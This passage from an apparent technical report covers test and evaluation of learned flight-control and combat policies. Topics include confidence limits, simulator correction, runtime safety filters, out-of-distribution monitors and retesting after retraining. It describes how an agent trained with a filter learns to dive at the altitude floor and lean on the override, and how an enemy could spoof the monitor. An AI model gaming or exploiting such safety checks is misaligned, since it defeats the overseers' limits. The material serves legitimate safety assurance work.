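| VENOM, 2026 | Standard F-16 | Not stated | None |

For ACE as a whole, Air & Space Forces Magazine describes agents that earned rewards over billions of simulated runs, which fits reinforcement learning. However, the earlier AlphaDogfight entries ranged from hand-written rules to pure machine learning, so a tester shouldn't assume that every ACE team used the same method.

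### What a run without failures proves

Since the pass rates are not public, the most favourable case is a useful illustration. Suppose every one of 100 live trials succeeded. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n independent successes in a row is (1 − f)^n. The 95 per cent upper limit is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is roughly 3 divided by n, unless n is very small.

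| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% |
| 6 | 39.3% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 27 | 10.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Even after a hundred trials without a failure, the failure rate could therefore be as high as about 3 per cent. If five agents split those trials equally, each would have only 20, and the limit for any one agent would be about 14 per cent. An agent that beats a pilot 5–0 could still lose as many as 45 per cent of its fights against that pilot.

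These limits assume that the trials are independent. Test points on the same flight are not, because they share the weather, the aircraft, the crew and usually the software. In the extreme case, everything on a flight succeeds or fails together, so six flights count as six trials and the upper limit is 39 per cent. For a programme like Have Remy, the correct upper limit would lie between 3 and 39 per cent, and a tester can narrow that range by spreading each agent's test points over as many days and aircraft as possible.

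A modest claim doesn't take many live trials. To support 85 per cent survival in one condition at 95 per cent confidence, a tester needs 19 successes without a failure, or 29 successes in 30 trials. The tester has to fix the number of trials in advance, because continuing until the results look good enough would invalidate the calculation. Supporting 99 per cent survival at the same confidence takes 299 successes without a failure, which few flight programmes could afford.

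### Stretching live trials with paired runs

A small number of live trials can be more informative if the tester repeats each one in the simulator. Suppose policy 4.2 survives 86 per cent of 10,000 simulated engagements. The tester picks 40 engagements at random from the same set of conditions and flies them for real. The aircraft survives 32, or 80 per cent. The tester then replays those 40 in the simulator, with the same starting positions and the recorded wind, and the simulated aircraft survives 34, or 85 per cent. The results differ in two engagements, and in both the aircraft survived in simulation but not in the live trial.

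On these 40 engagements, the simulator was 5 points too optimistic. Subtracting that error from the large simulated sample gives

corrected estimate = 86 + (80 − 85) = 81 per cent

The gain is in precision. The live trials alone have a 95 per cent margin of 12 points, because survival varies a lot from one engagement to the next. The correction depends only on the difference between each live trial and its replay, and that difference is 0 in 38 cases and −1 in two. Its variance is 0.05 − 0.05² = 0.0475, compared with 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the live results. The standard error of the corrected estimate is

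√( 0.0475/40 + 0.86 × 0.14/10,000 ) = 0.035

so the margin is about 7 points. Live trials alone would need about 133 flights to match it.

Statisticians call the method prediction-powered inference. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested it on a robot arm that picks up objects. The policies had learned from demonstrations rather than by reinforcement, but the method works the same way for both because it needs only the results. With 60 paired trials and up to 700 extra simulations, the confidence interval for one policy shrank from 18.7 to 16 points. Compared with testing on the real robot alone, the method reduced the number of real trials needed for the same precision by about a quarter for that policy and about a fifth for a second.

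That gain is far smaller than in the example with 40 flights, which assumes a simulator that predicts 38 of the 40 engagements correctly. The correlation between live and simulated results is 0.84 in that example, compared with 0.72 and 0.59 for the robot. When Badithela and colleagues limited the second policy to three of its four starting positions, the correlation fell to about zero and the simulations did not help.

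Too much disagreement can make the corrected estimate less precise than the estimate from live data alone. Suppose the totals are still 32 and 34, but the aircraft survived six engagements only in simulation and another four only in flight. The estimate is still 81 per cent, but the margin grows to 15 points, compared with 12 from live data alone. Running a million more simulations would not help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 40 pairs. A tester can check for this before running a large batch of simulations by comparing the variance of the differences with the variance of the live results. Badithela and colleagues reduced some of the disagreement by replaying each trial 20 times from slightly different positions and averaging the results.

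Too few mismatches in a small sample can also make the margin of error misleadingly narrow. If the simulator is wrong about 5 per cent of engagements, there is a 13 per cent chance that none of the 40 pairs will differ. The simple formula would then give a margin of less than one point, which is far too narrow for 40 flights. The 7-point margin in the example is probably too narrow as well, because it depends on just two mismatches. Badithela and colleagues use intervals that remain valid in small samples, though they are wider. They warn that a related method, control variates, can give intervals that contain the true value less often than their stated confidence level.

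Random selection is essential, but flight testers have good reasons to avoid it. The 2023 dogfights began with safer defensive manoeuvres and became more dangerous as confidence grew. If most of the pairs come from gentle engagements, the correction will miss the simulator's errors at the edge of the flight envelope. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which applies the same correction to robots, picks the real trials uniformly at random from the full list of test conditions. Where this is unsafe, the tester can calculate a separate correction for each group of conditions and give no corrected estimate for conditions that nobody has flown.

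When engineers recreate a surprising flight in simulation, as Lockheed Martin's did, they adjust the simulator until it matches. Comparing the simulator with that flight then no longer shows how wrong the simulator is about the next one. The tester should therefore withhold some flights from the engineers until the correction has been calculated.

The policy also has to be the same in both halves of a pair. In a programme that changes its software between flights, most of the live data comes from older versions. *X4Val* (2026) can use such data without exact pairs. It trains a neural network to predict real results from the available live and simulated data, then uses the predictions to reduce the variance of the live estimate. This could suit a programme like the X-62A's, but the benefit depends on how well results from old versions predict those of the new one, and a retrained policy may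 have changed in the situations that matter.

None of these methods can correct an error that the live trial and its replay share. In Have Remy, the missile was simulated even when the aircraft was real. If the missile model turns too slowly, the agent escapes too easily in both the live trial and the replay, so the results match and the correction is zero. The tester cannot fix this by running a better missile model against the recorded flight path, because the agent would have reacted to the faster-turning missile and flown a different path. The tester has to refly at least some of the live engagements with the new model.

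## Safety limits that do not depend on the policy

A policy can pass every simulated and live test and still do something dangerous in a situation the tests did not cover. Engineers can limit the harm with runtime assurance, a separate mechanism that overrides the policy when it is about to break a safety limit. Pilots already fly with one such mechanism, the automatic ground collision avoidance system. It predicts the aircraft's path and, if the path leads into the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up, even if the pilot is unconscious.

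A rule such as "stay above 1,000 metres" is far simpler than a neural network, so engineers can analyse it mathematically. If the analysis is right, the rule holds for any policy, including one that exploits simulator errors or has learned the wrong goal. The analysis depends on the aircraft, so it may not hold for a different one.

### Switches and filters

The simplest design has a monitor, a switching rule and a backup controller. For the missile-evading agent, the monitor might predict the aircraft's lowest altitude over the next ten seconds. If the prediction is below 1,000 metres, the switching rule hands control to an autopilot that levels the wings and climbs. The rule returns control to the agent only when the prediction is above a higher threshold, say 1,500 metres. With a single threshold, control could switch back and forth several times a second.

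A switch takes all control away from the policy, even when a small correction would be enough. A filter changes each command only as much as safety requires. Engineers can build one from a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive when the aircraft is safe and zero at the limit. The filter enforces the condition

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and γ is a positive constant. The safety margin may shrink, but only ever more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative.

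For a minimum altitude of 1,000 metres, h is the aircraft's altitude minus 1,000. The rate of change of h is the climb rate, so the condition limits how fast the aircraft may descend. With γ at 0.1 per second, the aircraft may descend at up to 100 metres a second at 2,000 metres, up to 50 at 1,500 metres, and not at all at 1,000 metres.

The policy controls the descent rate only indirectly, though. Pulling the stick changes the load on the wings, which gradually bends the flight path, so the filter has to act before the aircraft exceeds its limit. An aircraft descending at 50 metres a second at 1,500 metres is at its limit. One second later it will be about 50 metres lower, where the limit is 45 metres a second. It must therefore slow its descent by about 5 metres a second every second, which takes a pull of about 1.5 g. The filter raises a 1 g command to 1.5 g but leaves a 2 g command unchanged.

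Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) handle this extra step in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* by applying the condition a second time, to a function that includes the aircraft's velocity. Their filter then picks the safe command closest to the original. They acknowledge that the basic method assumes the aircraft can carry out any command. With γ at 0.5, an aircraft diving at 200 metres a second could continue down to 1,400 metres, but would then need to pull more than 10 g. If engineers cap the command at what the airframe can take, they lose the formal guarantee.

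The Guardrails system, which Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe, avoids this problem by simulating a backup manoeuvre many times during the flight. The manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn that uses only commands the aircraft can carry out. The system calculates how close the turn would bring the aircraft to any limit, then mixes the two sets of commands:

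command = (1 − λ) × original command + λ × backup command

The weight λ is close to 0 far from every limit and rises smoothly to 1 at the limit.

### What the guarantee assumes

An aircraft that starts in the safe region is guaranteed to stay there, whatever the policy commands. This guarantee applies to the aircraft as modelled in the Guardrails equations, which treat it as a single point in still air, with its nose always pointing along its flight path and a simple lag between command and response.

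Errors in the real system change where a safety limit takes effect. Suppose the altimeter reads 40 metres too high, the data arrives 150 milliseconds late, and a heavier aircraft takes a second longer to respond to a pull. At a descent rate of 50 metres a second, the aircraft could end up roughly 100 metres below the intended floor. At 200 metres a second, the same errors add up to about 270 metres. Engineers can raise the floor to compensate, but they need to measure the errors first, and a higher floor leaves the aircraft less room to manoeuvre.

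Moving to another aircraft can weaken the policy and its safety limits at the same time, because the same differences in physics, timing and sensors can affect both. The limits need their own test in the target environment, even if engineers have proved that they work on the original aircraft.

A filter can also satisfy its equations with a command that a real aircraft could not carry out. In one of Molnar and colleagues' simulations, an aircraft approached a geofence, a boundary it was not allowed to cross. The filter could change the aircraft's speed and pitch but could not make it roll, so it commanded the aircraft to stop in mid-air. This kept the simulated aircraft from crossing the boundary, but a real fighter cannot stop in mid-air. A different barrier function that included the turn rate solved the problem.

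### Guardrails on the X-62A

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62A with the US Air Force Test Pilot School between 9 and 20 September 2024. Over five flights, the system passed all 14 test points. A human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break the limits.

In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed between them. In another, the pilot kept trying to roll towards a geofence for about 25 seconds while the aircraft flew parallel to it. The hardest test combined a geofence, an altitude floor and a load limit, and the pilot repeatedly tried to break them for ten minutes.

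The aircraft could pass a test without obeying every limit exactly. The measured load exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the equations assumed. Near the altitude floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. Guardrails also started to intervene quite far from the floor, which could prevent a missile-evading agent from using height that it needs. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, a hazard that none of the limits covered.

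These flights are good evidence that the method works on a real fighter against a determined pilot, but limited evidence of how often it would fail. Even if the test points had been 14 independent repeats of the same test, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be 19 per cent. The flights also did not test a learned policy. A policy that acts 20 times a second could alternate between commands faster than any pilot, which might make the bobbing near the floor worse.

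### A learned controller in simulation

Molnar and colleagues combined a filter with a controller trained by reinforcement learning, but only in simulation, using a detailed model of the X-62A based on flight data. The controller's task was to hold a given altitude, heading and speed, which is much easier than air combat. When another aircraft approached on a collision course, the filter changed the controller's commands and the two aircraft missed each other.

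The filter used a much simpler aircraft model than the simulator did, so the result shows that a filter can tolerate some mismatch. But the result comes from a single scenario, and the researchers tuned the filter to keep the aircraft within other limits, such as its angle of attack. The test doesn't show how the same settings would perform in encounters they had not tuned it for.

In April 2026, during a later X-62A test programme called HAVE HOLIDAYS, the Test Pilot School installed a third party's autonomous agent and tested "enhanced safety rules" meant to keep autonomous vehicles within limits that their users set. Kohler doesn't say whether the rules constrained that agent, and gives no results. There is therefore still no published measurement of how well such limits restrain a learned policy on a real aircraft.

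### Detecting unfamiliar situations

A barrier function covers only the dangers engineers have listed. Another kind of monitor checks whether the current situation resembles those in the policy's training. If the situation is unfamiliar, the system can warn the pilot or switch to a backup. The Department of Defense suggests checking whether the state was rare in training, whether the policy's output is outside its usual range, and whether a tiny change in the input would change the output.

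A detector monitoring a policy often needs to look at more than one observation at a time. Suppose the aircraft is flying at 250 metres a second and turning at 5 degrees a second, both of which are normal. If the policy ordered a full turn half a second ago, the aircraft should be turning much faster by now. The slow turn suggests a damaged control surface or a different aircraft, but a detector can notice this only if it considers both the action and what followed it.

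Some detectors learn to predict the next state from the current state and action, and measure how wrong the prediction was. Others add up small errors over time. The cumulative sum method subtracts the normal error and a small allowance from each new error, adds the result to a running total, and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. If the normal error is 1.0, the allowance 0.2 and the new average error 1.5, the total grows by 0.3 per step on average, and an alarm set at 6 would sound after about 20 steps. This can reveal a slow fault even when no single reading looks abnormal.

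*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander with nine kinds of fault. Each result is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a moment with the fault than to a normal moment, so guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect detector would get 1. The best result was 0.999 for sensor noise, but only 0.697 for delayed observations and 0.636 for a fault that changed the lander's motion only when its main engine fired. The cumulative sum detector averaged 0.495 across all the faults, no better than guessing, so a method that makes sense in theory still needs testing on the system in question.

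These results are worrying for transfer, because delays and changed responses to commands are among the most likely differences between two aircraft.

The best recent results come from the same team's *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), which compared 15 detectors on six simulated tasks, with ten policies for each task. The top detector scored 0.958. When set to catch 95 per cent of abnormal moments, it also flagged 12.8 per cent of normal ones. It checked each step in less than two millionths of a second, so it should be fast enough to use on an aircraft.

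That detector compares two predictions, one forwards in time and one backwards. The backward prediction did not help, and the researchers recommend a simpler version without it. Averaging the score over the last 20 steps helped more than anything else they measured, although it also delays the alarm.

The score of 0.958 covers only the four kinds of fault whose severity the researchers could control properly in all six tasks. It excludes delayed observations and the engine-type fault, so the higher score is not evidence that detectors have become better at the hard cases.

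A detector's score often rises towards the end of an episode even when nothing is wrong. In the later study, eight of the 15 detectors seemed to find faults in fault-free episodes when the researchers compared late moments with early ones. Testers need to compare each moment with the same moment in a normal episode, which removes this error.

### The false-alarm problem

Even a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent produces frequent false alarms when a policy makes many decisions. A policy that makes ten decisions a second makes 600 a minute, so a monitor with that rate would give six false alarms a minute. At the 12.8 per cent in Mittag and colleagues' results, it would give about 77. Limiting false alarms to one an hour would require a rate of about 0.003 per cent.

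Most flags will also be false if unfamiliar situations are rare. Suppose an agent makes ten decisions a second and meets an unfamiliar situation for one minute in every ten hours of flight. If the monitor flags 95 per cent of the decisions in that minute and 1 per cent of all others, it flags 570 decisions correctly and about 3,600 wrongly, so only about one flag in seven is correct. A crew that gets so many false flags will probably start to ignore them.

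One remedy is to sound the alarm only after three flagged decisions in a row. At the 1 per cent rate, this would reduce false alarms to about one every 28 hours if flags were independent. They are not, because the same gust can affect several decisions in a row, so testers have to count false alarms in long recordings of normal flight. Waiting for two more decisions also delays a real alarm by 0.2 seconds.

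An alarm is useful only if the backup does better than the policy in the situation that triggered it. In the invented example of the heavy fighter with a late warning, a monitor that correctly detected the unfamiliar situation and switched to the simple script would have reduced survival from 35 to 30 per cent. In the light fighter, where the script survived 60 per cent of engagements, false alarms that triggered the script in half of all engagements would reduce survival from 90 to 75 per cent.

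### Testing the policy and its limits together

The Department of Defense warns that runtime assurance adds failure modes. According to its guidebook, testers have to verify that the monitor detects problems in real time, that switching works quickly in both directions, and that the backup performs the mission adequately. If the backup is a human, testers also have to check for fatigue and slow responses. The onboard computer has to run everything within its power and cooling limits.

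Testers can start with the limits alone. The guarantee is supposed to hold for any policy, so they can feed the filter random commands, sudden reversals, and commands from an agent trained to break the limits. They should repeat these tests with sensor errors and delays, because the assumptions are weakest under those conditions.

Next, testers can run the same engagements with the filter on and off. The filter-off runs belong in simulation, or at least far above any real danger. The figures below are invented.

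| Policy | Filter | Survived | Went below the altitude floor | Interventions per engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the filter | Off | 88% | 3% | None possible |
| Trained without the filter | On | 89% | 0% | 0.1 |
| Trained with the filter | On | 91% | 0% | 4.2 |
| Trained with the filter | Off | 62% | 31% | None possible |

The policy trained with the filter looks slightly better when the filter is on, but it has learned to dive at the floor and let the filter pull it out. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) concludes that training with runtime assurance always carries a risk that the policy will come to depend on it. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) points out that this dependence is not a problem if the filter stays on in use, and that developers can reduce it by changing the training.

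Assuming that the filter will always work is risky in defence, because battle damage or a jammed sensor could disable it. Another aircraft may have a different filter. Dependence on the filter is therefore another way a policy can fail to transfer, and a test with the filter always on would miss it.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy need not be designed around the filter to reach the best performance that the safety limits allow, if all training actions pass through the filter. The proof concerns what training can achieve in the long run, so a particular policy may still fall short, for example by repeatedly triggering the filter and oscillating, much as the X-62A did near its altitude floor.

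Counting interventions helps to find such problems. Testers first need to define an intervention, because a blending filter like Guardrails always changes the command slightly. They might count any change of more than 0.1 g, and record how long each one lasts and whether the aircraft survives. A rise in interventions can also be an early sign of a transfer problem. If the filter intervenes once every ten engagements in the simulator but three times per engagement in the aircraft, the policy is behaving differently, even if the survival rate is the same.

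### Failures inside the safe region

An aircraft can obey every limit and still fail its mission. If the missile-evading agent turns the wrong way at 5,000 metres, the missile hits it well above the altitude floor and inside the geofence. An agent that circles safely at the edge of the exercise area may protect nobody. Limits can prevent some of the worst accidents, but they don't improve the policy's tactics.

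These limits also do little to prevent an agent from choosing the wrong target. Engineers could add a rule against firing at friendly aircraft, but it would depend on the system that identifies aircraft. If that system labels a friendly aircraft as hostile, the rule will not block the shot. In network defence, a rule could stop an agent from disconnecting the air defence display, but it would not verify that the agent had removed the intruder.

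Limits can conflict with each other or with the mission. Molnar and colleagues note that determining when several barrier functions can work together is still an open problem in general. Even a single limit can endanger the aircraft if the only escape from a missile leads below the altitude floor. Commanders have to decide in advance whether the floor applies in that case, since there will be no time during the engagement.

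An enemy may also learn the limits. An aircraft that never pulls more than 4 g is easier to hit, and the enemy could force a switch to a weaker backup by sending false signals that the monitor flags as unfamiliar. Testers who train an opponent against the policy should therefore leave the filter and the monitor on so that the opponent can learn to exploit them too.

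## Retesting after a policy is retrained or moved

Policy 4.2 or the conditions it is used in will probably change after testing. The air force may want it on another aircraft, the developer may train it further, or the enemy may give missile M1 new guidance software. Repeating every test after each change would cost too much, mainly because of the live flights, but skipping them all would mean relying on results for a different system or threat. How much of the old evidence still applies depends on what changed.

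| Change | Earlier evidence that still counts | What to run first |
|---|---|---|
| Same policy on a new aircraft | Results for conditions in which the new aircraft responds to commands as the old one did | A ground check of command signs, delays and controller settings, then the frozen policy in a simulator of the new aircraft |
| Fine-tuned policy | Old success rates, at a discount, and the list of known failures | The old tests in the source environment, with both versions of the policy |
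| Policy retrained from scratch | Results from other seeds of the same recipe, and the simulator's validation where the new policy flies in similar states | The full set of simulated tests |
| Policy that keeps learning in use | Results for the last saved version only | A fixed set of tests on a saved copy, at regular intervals |
| Same policy, changed opponent | Handling, timing and the tests of the safety limits | The frozen policy against the new opponent, then an opponent trained against it |

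A policy can fail after it is moved even if none of its parameters change. In Sun and Tan's F-22 tests, the wrong controller settings alone took a policy from winning most of its fights to winning none. Checking the settings on the ground takes minutes and could catch such a mismatch before anyone pays for a flight.

A change in the opponent is easy to overlook because nothing on the aircraft changes, so no software record will prompt a retest. Someone has to follow the intelligence on the missile and reassess the claim when that intelligence changes.

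Further training can change many individual test results while barely changing the failure rate. For *DreamTest*, researchers retested finished agents on cases the agents had met during training. With a simulated humanoid that had to stay upright, 7.9 per cent of 10,658 outcomes changed. The failure rate fell only from 7.0 to 6.6 per cent, because 439 failures became passes and 406 passes became failures. More than half of the finished agent's failures were in cases that the training log listed as passes, so a tester who reran only the old failures would have missed them. Some of the changes may be due to chance, since agents try random actions during training.

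### What fine-tuning does to old abilities

Fine-tuning starts from the old parameters and changes them, and a neural network does not store new behaviour separately from old. The same parameters produce the opening turn and the last-second break away from the missile, so an update that improves one can spoil the other. Training corrects the damage only in situations that the agent still encounters.

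Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, explain how forgetting during fine-tuning can ruin a transfer. They divide the new task's states into those close to the start and those the agent reaches only after handling the close ones. On the heavy fighter, for example, the old policy might begin its opening turn too late and get hit after eight seconds. The agent would then practise almost nothing but opening turns, and its previously good skill in the closing seconds would decay because no episode lasted that long. The agent would have to relearn the ending after mastering the opening.

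They showed this with a simulated robot arm that had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a bolt from a wall and push another object around a wall, all in one episode. The starting policy could do the last two jobs but not the first two. After ordinary fine-tuning, it did no better than a policy trained from scratch. In another version, the researchers stored situations from the original training and penalised the policy for departing from its original actions in those situations. That policy completed all four jobs in 80 per cent of episodes.

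A remedy for forgetting that works on one task can fail on another. In the dungeon game NetHack, the most effective remedy was to penalise the agent for departing from the old policy's actions in any situation it met during fine-tuning. This raised the score from about 5,000 to 10,000 points, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it. On the robot arm, the same remedy failed completely because it also made the agent copy the old policy in the two jobs that policy could not do. A test is therefore still needed when a developer says that training included protection against forgetting.

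Wołczyk and colleagues measured success only in the new task. Losses in the old task could be larger, because fine-tuning may never return to it. If some squadrons still fly the light fighter, the tester has to rerun the light-fighter tests. Rerunning them is worthwhile even if none do, because the old scores provide a direct comparison and the old tests include rare situations that could also arise in the heavy fighter but may not have come up during fine-tuning.

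Some of these tests should start late in the engagement. To measure forgetting in NetHack, the researchers started 200 episodes at points where a strong program had first entered a deeper level. The agent itself seldom reached those levels. A tester could similarly start engagements with the missile five seconds from impact.

A policy that keeps learning can lose abilities even if its environment stays the same. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes this happening to language models during continued reinforcement learning on a fixed dataset. As a model changes, so do the attempts it learns from. Replaying past successes reduced the losses. The size of the effect may differ in a fighter aircraft, but the mechanism applies there too, since a policy's actions determine which situations it meets. It is probably safest to keep a frozen copy in use while a second copy learns,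 and to swap them only after the second has passed its tests.

### Initial score, learning speed and final score

When an agent trains further in a new environment, researchers usually compare it with one that starts there from scratch. They compare the agents' scores before any further training, the number of episodes each needs to reach a given score, and their scores once learning levels off. Only the first measure applies to a frozen policy. None measures the transfer gap, because each compares two agents in a single environment.

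An early study from the Netherlands Aerospace Centre, *Transfer Learning of Air Combat Behavior* (Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues, 2016), used all three measures. The researchers trained two simulated F-16s to defeat a single enemy that switched between three tactics. They then added a second enemy and let the F-16s continue learning for 150 engagements. They repeated this 150 times for each enemy tactic, with and without the earlier experience. The agents used dynamic scripting, which adjusts the weights of hand-written rules such as "if I detect an incoming missile, turn right 180 degrees". Each cell shows the figure for learning from scratch, followed by the figure for transfer.

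| Enemy tactic | Won in the first engagement | Won in the last 30 | Engagements needed to reach final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol and engage | 43%, 79% | 74%, 81% | 37, 11 |
| Also evade missiles | 33%, 49% | 56%, 62% | 84, 30 |
| Engage at closer range | 55%, 77% | 69%, 75% | 30, 1 |
| Lead-trail (new to the agents) | 20%, 37% | 53%, 58% | 64, 86 |

In the lead-trail tactic, the first enemy turns away to draw the pair after it, which gives the second enemy, flying behind, a clear shot. The experienced agents started and finished better against this tactic, but won about 9 per cent fewer engagements over the whole learning period. Toubman and colleagues suggest that the agents had to unlearn rules that had worked well enough before. An experienced agent may therefore perform poorly for a time after a change, which matters if it is learning in service.

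The figures for learning speed are less reliable than the others. Each group had to reach its own final level, so the experienced agents had to reach 58 per cent against lead-trail and the beginners only 53. A fair comparison would set the same level for both. The totals also omit the hundred or so engagements from which the experienced agents had already learned.

The experienced agents won 79 per cent of their first engagements against two patrolling enemies, compared with 64 per cent at the end of their training against one. By the definition of the transfer gap, they did better in the target than in the source. This is probably because the second enemy gave them another easy target, as the researchers suggest. The study is decent evidence that experience can carry over between related scenarios, but a neural network might behave differently from a list of weighted rules. The researchers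 did not retest the agents against a single enemy, so the study provides no evidence about forgetting.

### Network defenders and new attackers

Singh, Rathbun and colleagues (2024) changed the opponent instead of the number of opponents in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense*. Their agents defend the simulated network of the fourth CAGE Challenge. Each agent has one policy for investigating computers, another for cleaning or restoring them, and a master policy that chooses between the two.

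The researchers first trained the investigating policy against an attacker that scans the network aggressively. This policy needed a short round of fine-tuning for each new attacker, because each one sets off a different pattern of alerts. The recovery policy worked without changes, because it responds to clear signs of infection that vary little between attackers. The researchers then trained a new master policy to use the fine-tuned policies. The table gives average rewards over 100 episodes, with the standard deviation between episodes. Rewards closer to zero are better.

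| Attacker | Parts trained from scratch | Fine-tuned parts |
|---|---|---|
| Default | −182 ± 66 | −186 ± 81 |
| Stealthy | −185 ± 91 | −163 ± 58 |
| Focused on the critical service | −279 ± 98 | −265 ± 82 |
| Aggressive (the original) | −208 ± 86 | Not reported |

Fine-tuning seems to have worked about as well as training from scratch. Only the 22-point gain against the stealthy attacker is larger than chance in the test episodes would explain, and it barely exceeds the 95 per cent margin of about 21 points. That margin also leaves out differences between training seeds. The last cell matters most in a retest, because an attacker who has switched to the new method may go back to the old one.

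The recovery policy should be retested even though nobody changed it, because the new master policy determines when it runs and therefore which infected computers it has to handle. Its old results apply only to situations that also arise with the new master policy. The comparison should also include a simple baseline. A fixed rule, "recover if there are signs of infection, otherwise investigate", scored better than the learned master policy against all four attackers.

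### Testing whether an agent can adapt

Before commanders let an agent learn in service, they need to know how large a change it can adapt to and what it forgets as it adapts. Biagiola and Tonella (2022) developed a test for this in *Testing the Plasticity of Reinforcement Learning Based Systems*.

1. The tester changes some settings of the environment, such as the length and friction in a pole-balancing task.
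2. The trained agent continues learning there for half its original training time. The tester repeats this three times with different seeds.
3. The agent counts as having adapted if its score comes within 20 per cent of the original score in at least two of the three runs.
4. The tester puts the adapted agent back in the original environment. A loss of more than 5 per cent counts as forgetting.
5. The search makes the settings harder until adaptation fails, then narrows the gap between a success and a failure until the two settings are close together. Many such pairs trace out the adaptation frontier.

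The program uses results from neighbouring settings to estimate whether the agent can adapt to the untested ones, then calculates the share of settings to which it can adapt. Biagiola and Tonella tried it with three standard learning algorithms (PPO, DQN and SAC) on four simple control tasks. These are the results for two of the tasks, with two settings varied in each.

| Task and algorithm | Settings the agent adapted to | Of those, settings without forgetting |
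|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing, PPO | 29% | 95% |
| Pole balancing, DQN | 27% | 76% |
| Pole balancing, SAC | 12% | 86% |
| Car on a hill, PPO | 1.0% | 55% |
| Car on a hill, DQN | 0.4% | 80% |
| Car on a hill, SAC | 0.2% | 82% |

In the hill task, the algorithm that adapted best also forgot most. The researchers suggest that DQN and SAC forget less because they store and replay old experience, while PPO does not. This can't be the whole explanation, because PPO forgot least in pole balancing. Doubling the extra learning time raised the share of settings that agents adapted to by 35 per cent on average, but lowered the share in which they did not forget by 10 per cent.

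In pole balancing, DQN forgot the original task after adapting to one group of settings with moderate pole lengths and low friction, but not after adapting to the surrounding settings. Forgetting therefore did not consistently increase with the size of the change, so a tester can't assume that adapting to a small change is safe because adapting to a larger one was.

The percentages depend on how wide a range of settings the tester chooses, so they are useful for comparing algorithms but of little use for judging one alone. The 20 per cent allowance is also generous for a weapon, since an agent whose survival rate fell from 90 to 72 per cent would count as having adapted. The written claim should set the threshold instead. The main obstacle is computing time. Agents learn these tasks in minutes, but if a policy takes a week to train, the three half-length runs for a single setting would take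 more than ten days of computing.

### Old logs and old test cases

A developer with a million recorded engagements from policy 4.2 may propose to estimate the survival rate of policy 4.3 from them, without new runs. There is a standard method, called importance sampling. It gives more weight to recorded episodes that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. If the environment is unchanged, its terms cancel from the probability of an episode, and the weight is

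w = π_new(a₀|s₀)/π_old(a₀|s₀) × π_new(a₁|s₁)/π_old(a₁|s₁) × …

with one ratio for every step. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to choose each recorded action, an episode of 100 steps gets a weight of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. If each ratio is 0.9, the weight is about 0.00003. If one episode has a weight of 13,800 and 999 others have a weight of 1, the average depends almost entirely on whether the aircraft survived that one engagement.

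The ratios are rarely all above 1 or all below 1, so this is an extreme case. If each ratio is 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, the average of w² is 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, and a thousand recorded episodes are equivalent to about 370 new ones (1,000/2.7). For the 600-step missile engagement, by the same calculation, they are equivalent to two or three. The method therefore suits short tasks and very small updates.

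Reweighting works even less well with policies that always take their most probable action, because an episode gets a weight of zero if the new policy would have acted differently even once. If the aircraft has changed too, the environment's terms in the weight no longer cancel, and the tester would need to know exactly how the two aircraft differ.

Old starting situations are more useful than old outcomes, because a tester can run the new policy from them. But Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* that most search methods produce situations that defeat one particular policy, and that it is unclear how relevant these are to another. They instead run every candidate situation with several policies. They drop a situation if every policy fails, since it may be impossible, and otherwise rate its difficulty by the share of policies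 that fail. They then keep the hardest situation for each of many kinds of behaviour. In four simulated environments, these tests exposed more weaknesses than tests selected with one policy.

Using the developer's discarded policies to select test engagements would take little extra work, but it excludes engagements that every old policy lost, even though a better policy might survive some of them. It also cannot reveal a weakness that only the new policy has, so the tester still needs a fresh search.

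### Discounting old results

Old success rates can still inform an estimate if they count for less than new ones. Suppose the old policy passed 90 of 100 tests and the new one has passed 14 of 20. Let a be the weight of each old test, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (as good as new). If every success rate was equally plausible before any testing, which statisticians call a uniform prior, the estimated success rate is

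(1 + 14 + 90a) / (2 + 20 + 100a)

The 1 and the 2 come from the prior. The last column gives the probability that the new policy meets a claim of 85 per cent.

| Weight of old tests | Estimated success rate | Probability of at least 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 79% | 15% |
| 1 | 86% | 65% |

The same 20 new tests can make the policy look like a clear failure or a likely success, depending on the weight given to the old data. That weight is a judgement, so the tester should choose it before seeing the new results and report the estimate for several weights. The new results can also show that a weight is too high. If the new policy still succeeded 90 per cent of the time, it would pass 14 or fewer tests in only about one of every 90 sets of 20, so counting the old data in full is hard to defend here.

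Experience with earlier updates can inform the weight. If the true success rates of successive versions typically differ by s, then n old tests are worth about

v / (s² + v/n)

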